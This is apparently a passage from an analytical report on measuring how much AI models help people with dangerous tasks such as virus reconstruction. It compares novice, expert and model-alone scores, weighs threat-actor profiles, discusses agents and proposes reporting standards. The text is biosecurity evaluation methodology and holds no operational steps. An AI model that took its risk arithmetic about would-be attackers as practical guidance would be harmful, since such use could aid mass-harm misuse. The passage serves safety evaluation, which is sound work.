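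These cases show that users can sometimes beat the model, but not that they often do. When novices answer fixed questions with a strong model, the model's unassisted score is a reasonable rough ceiling on theirs, provided that the researchers prompted the model well. If the prompt was careless, a user could beat that score just by asking a better question.

Novices using a model can score lower than the model does alone, so the unassisted score is not a floor on what users achieve. On MBCT, the test of basic laboratory techniques, novices with models scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. Novices with models also scored well below models alone on LAB-Bench. Users can always copy the model's answers, but copying guarantees only the answers they get from their own prompts, and they have to know that copying is the best choice.

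OpenAI views its test results as a lower bound on what the most capable attackers could get from a model as techniques improve. That can be true even when the average novice scores far below those results. A practised user might score above 49% on MBCT with the same models that novices used to reach 25%.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right that a low score proves little, since someone else may prompt the model better. But a high model-alone score doesn't prove danger by itself, because it shows only that the model can produce the answer. The evaluator still has to show that the people of concern could obtain and use that answer.

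### Whose performance matters

The same score can greatly overstate misuse uplift for one user and understate it for another, so evaluators have to say which user it describes, but developers often don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Anthropic's policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, while Microsoft's also mentions experts with PhDs. For cyberattacks, the developer Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. At least three of the policies describe no attacker for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse.

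Most trials report how the average novice did. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong person to study, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model first. They argue that by the time a trial finds that novices can complete a dangerous task, models may have been helping people with some training for a long time. Hong and colleagues offer similar reasons why models may have helped trained researchers more than the novices in their trial.

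Other results seem to suggest the opposite. Across studies of medical AI, junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and novices with models outscored unaided experts on three of four biology tests. But the person who gains most is not necessarily the first to become dangerous. For example, a task might require a score of 70. If a model raises an expert from 60 to 72 and a novice from 10 to 45, the novice gains almost three times as much, but only the expert can then do the task.

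A better reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Imagine a country of 100 million people that includes 100,000 trained biologists, where one person in a million, whatever their training, wants to cause mass harm. About 100 people have the motive, and the expected number of biologists among them is 0.1. To pose the same total risk as the novices, the biologists would have to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed. But this calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Past attackers have included trained scientists, such as members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many people also fall between the two groups, with enough training to understand most of a task but a few gaps that a model could fill.

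Evaluators have good reasons to test both experts and novices. Novice trials show how many more people a model might enable, but their average score cannot provide the earlier warning that expert trials could.

#### The best users in a group

Even among novices, the average may matter less than the most successful few. Suppose users of one model average 45 with a standard deviation of 10, and users of a second average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the dangerous task needs 80, about 2 in 10,000 users of the first model reach it. About 228 in 10,000 users of the second do, roughly a hundred times as many despite the lower average.

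A small trial would probably miss them. With ten participants, the chance that at least one reaches 80 with the second model is only about 21%. With 77 participants, the number who had models in the Active Site trial, the chance is 83%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which Beam's developer had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant and the data included a large outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models can't show how either compares with the internet, and a sample this small can't rule out much. The outlier may be a fluke, or may be the kind of person the trial was meant to find. The developer could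 check by giving that person another task to see whether they do well again.

Unusual success can come from effort as well as talent. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were paid by the hour with no reward for doing well, and participants used Gemini Deep Research on only 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. In the Active Site trial, participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, post questions on forums or message anyone for help. A determined attacker would face none of these limits. But lifting them would also help people without models, so assisted scores could rise a good deal while uplift stayed the same or fell.

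There is little evidence yet about which novices gain most. Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped some people grow cells more than others, and found no clear effect of prior biology experience, experience with language models or performance on a reasoning test. We can't infer much about skilled users from this, because everyone in the trial was a beginner.

### When the model does the work itself

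Most of the losses described so far happen while a person passes information to and from the model. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions with software tools, such as running code and checking the result, without waiting for a person at each step. If an agent does a whole digital task, the user has fewer chances to leave something out or reject a good suggestion.

In the earlier invented example, people score 20 without a model and 45 with one, and the model alone scores 60. Someone who hands the whole task to an agent and gets the same result as the researchers also scores 60. This user's uplift is 40 points rather than 25, and the assistance gap is zero, so the shortcut gives exactly the right answer.

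Anthropic's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview is consistent with this. Working alone with software tools, the model wrote a virology protocol about as well as trained biologists who used the model. A novice who could start the same process might have got a protocol about as good as the biologists', but no novice tried. Someone also had to set up the tools and describe the task, and the test doesn't show how much skill that took.

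Researchers outside the AI companies are also studying agents. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Lee, Worland and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, examines whether agents can pick the right software and run it correctly, which a user would otherwise have to do. An agent that can do this removes one of the steps at which a novice could fail.

However, agents don't remove the need for human judgment. In a test, the agent gets a well-defined goal and its result is graded, whereas a novice may set the wrong goal and then has to decide whether the finished work is any good. Judging the work is hardest when the agent fails without reporting an error.

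None of this applies to manual work. If someone still has to handle the samples, the agent's score covers only the written instructions. If a laboratory robot handled them, evaluators could test the agent and robot together and get a true model-alone score for the physical task. That score would apply only to people who could use such a laboratory.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a misuse proxy only by comparing it with what people did. Where a trial exists, its report should give the control, assisted and model-alone scores on the same tasks, with the same model version and marking rules. It should say whether the model-alone score is an average or the best of several models or attempts, and how the researchers counted refusals. It should give a confidence interval for the assistance gap, which the report of the 2024 diagnosis trial omitted.

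The report should show the spread of scores as well as the average. In their overall comparison, Zhang and colleagues plotted the mean of the top half of performers beside the mean for everyone. The share of people who reach a stated threshold would be even more useful, because developers usually want to know whether anyone could do the task. For a small group, the simplest way to show the spread is to print every participant's score.

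The most informative addition would be a group told to ask the model in their own words and submit its final answer unchanged. Suppose the model alone scores 60, this group 50, and ordinary users 45. Ordinary users then lose 10 points because they get worse answers from the model than the researchers did, and another 5 because they reject or spoil good ones. If this group scored 42 instead, ordinary users' judgment would have added 3 points, and the whole loss would come from the answers they got. Better prompts would help in the second case, but some of the loss would remain in the first.

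An extra group costs money, but researchers can recruit fewer people by having each participant defer to the model on a random half of the questions and use their own judgment on the rest. Some participants will edit the model's answers despite the instruction, and researchers can check the chat logs for this.

After running their laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that uplift studies should describe how a model changes people's behaviour and should not aim for statistical tests, because nobody currently needs a single "go/no-go" answer. Their case for description is good, and their own observations were more useful than their scores. But developers base release decisions partly on such studies, and they can't tell from a description of ten people how large an effect the study might have missed. A deferring group would serve both purposes by giving a number and showing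 where people lose points.

Reporting standards don't yet settle these matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies and acknowledges that it omits some relevant details. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because different research communities use the word for different questions. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions, to make results easier to compare. These would also help with the deferring group, because researchers could reuse the same tasks when a new model came out.

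A developer with no time for a trial can still make its score easier to interpret. It can describe the user it has in mind, including their training, time and money, and explain why the prompts and number of attempts suit that user. It can add a control score from people with similar training. It can also give a range for uplift based on the share of a model's lead that people gained in earlier trials, even if that range runs from none of the lead to nearly all of it.
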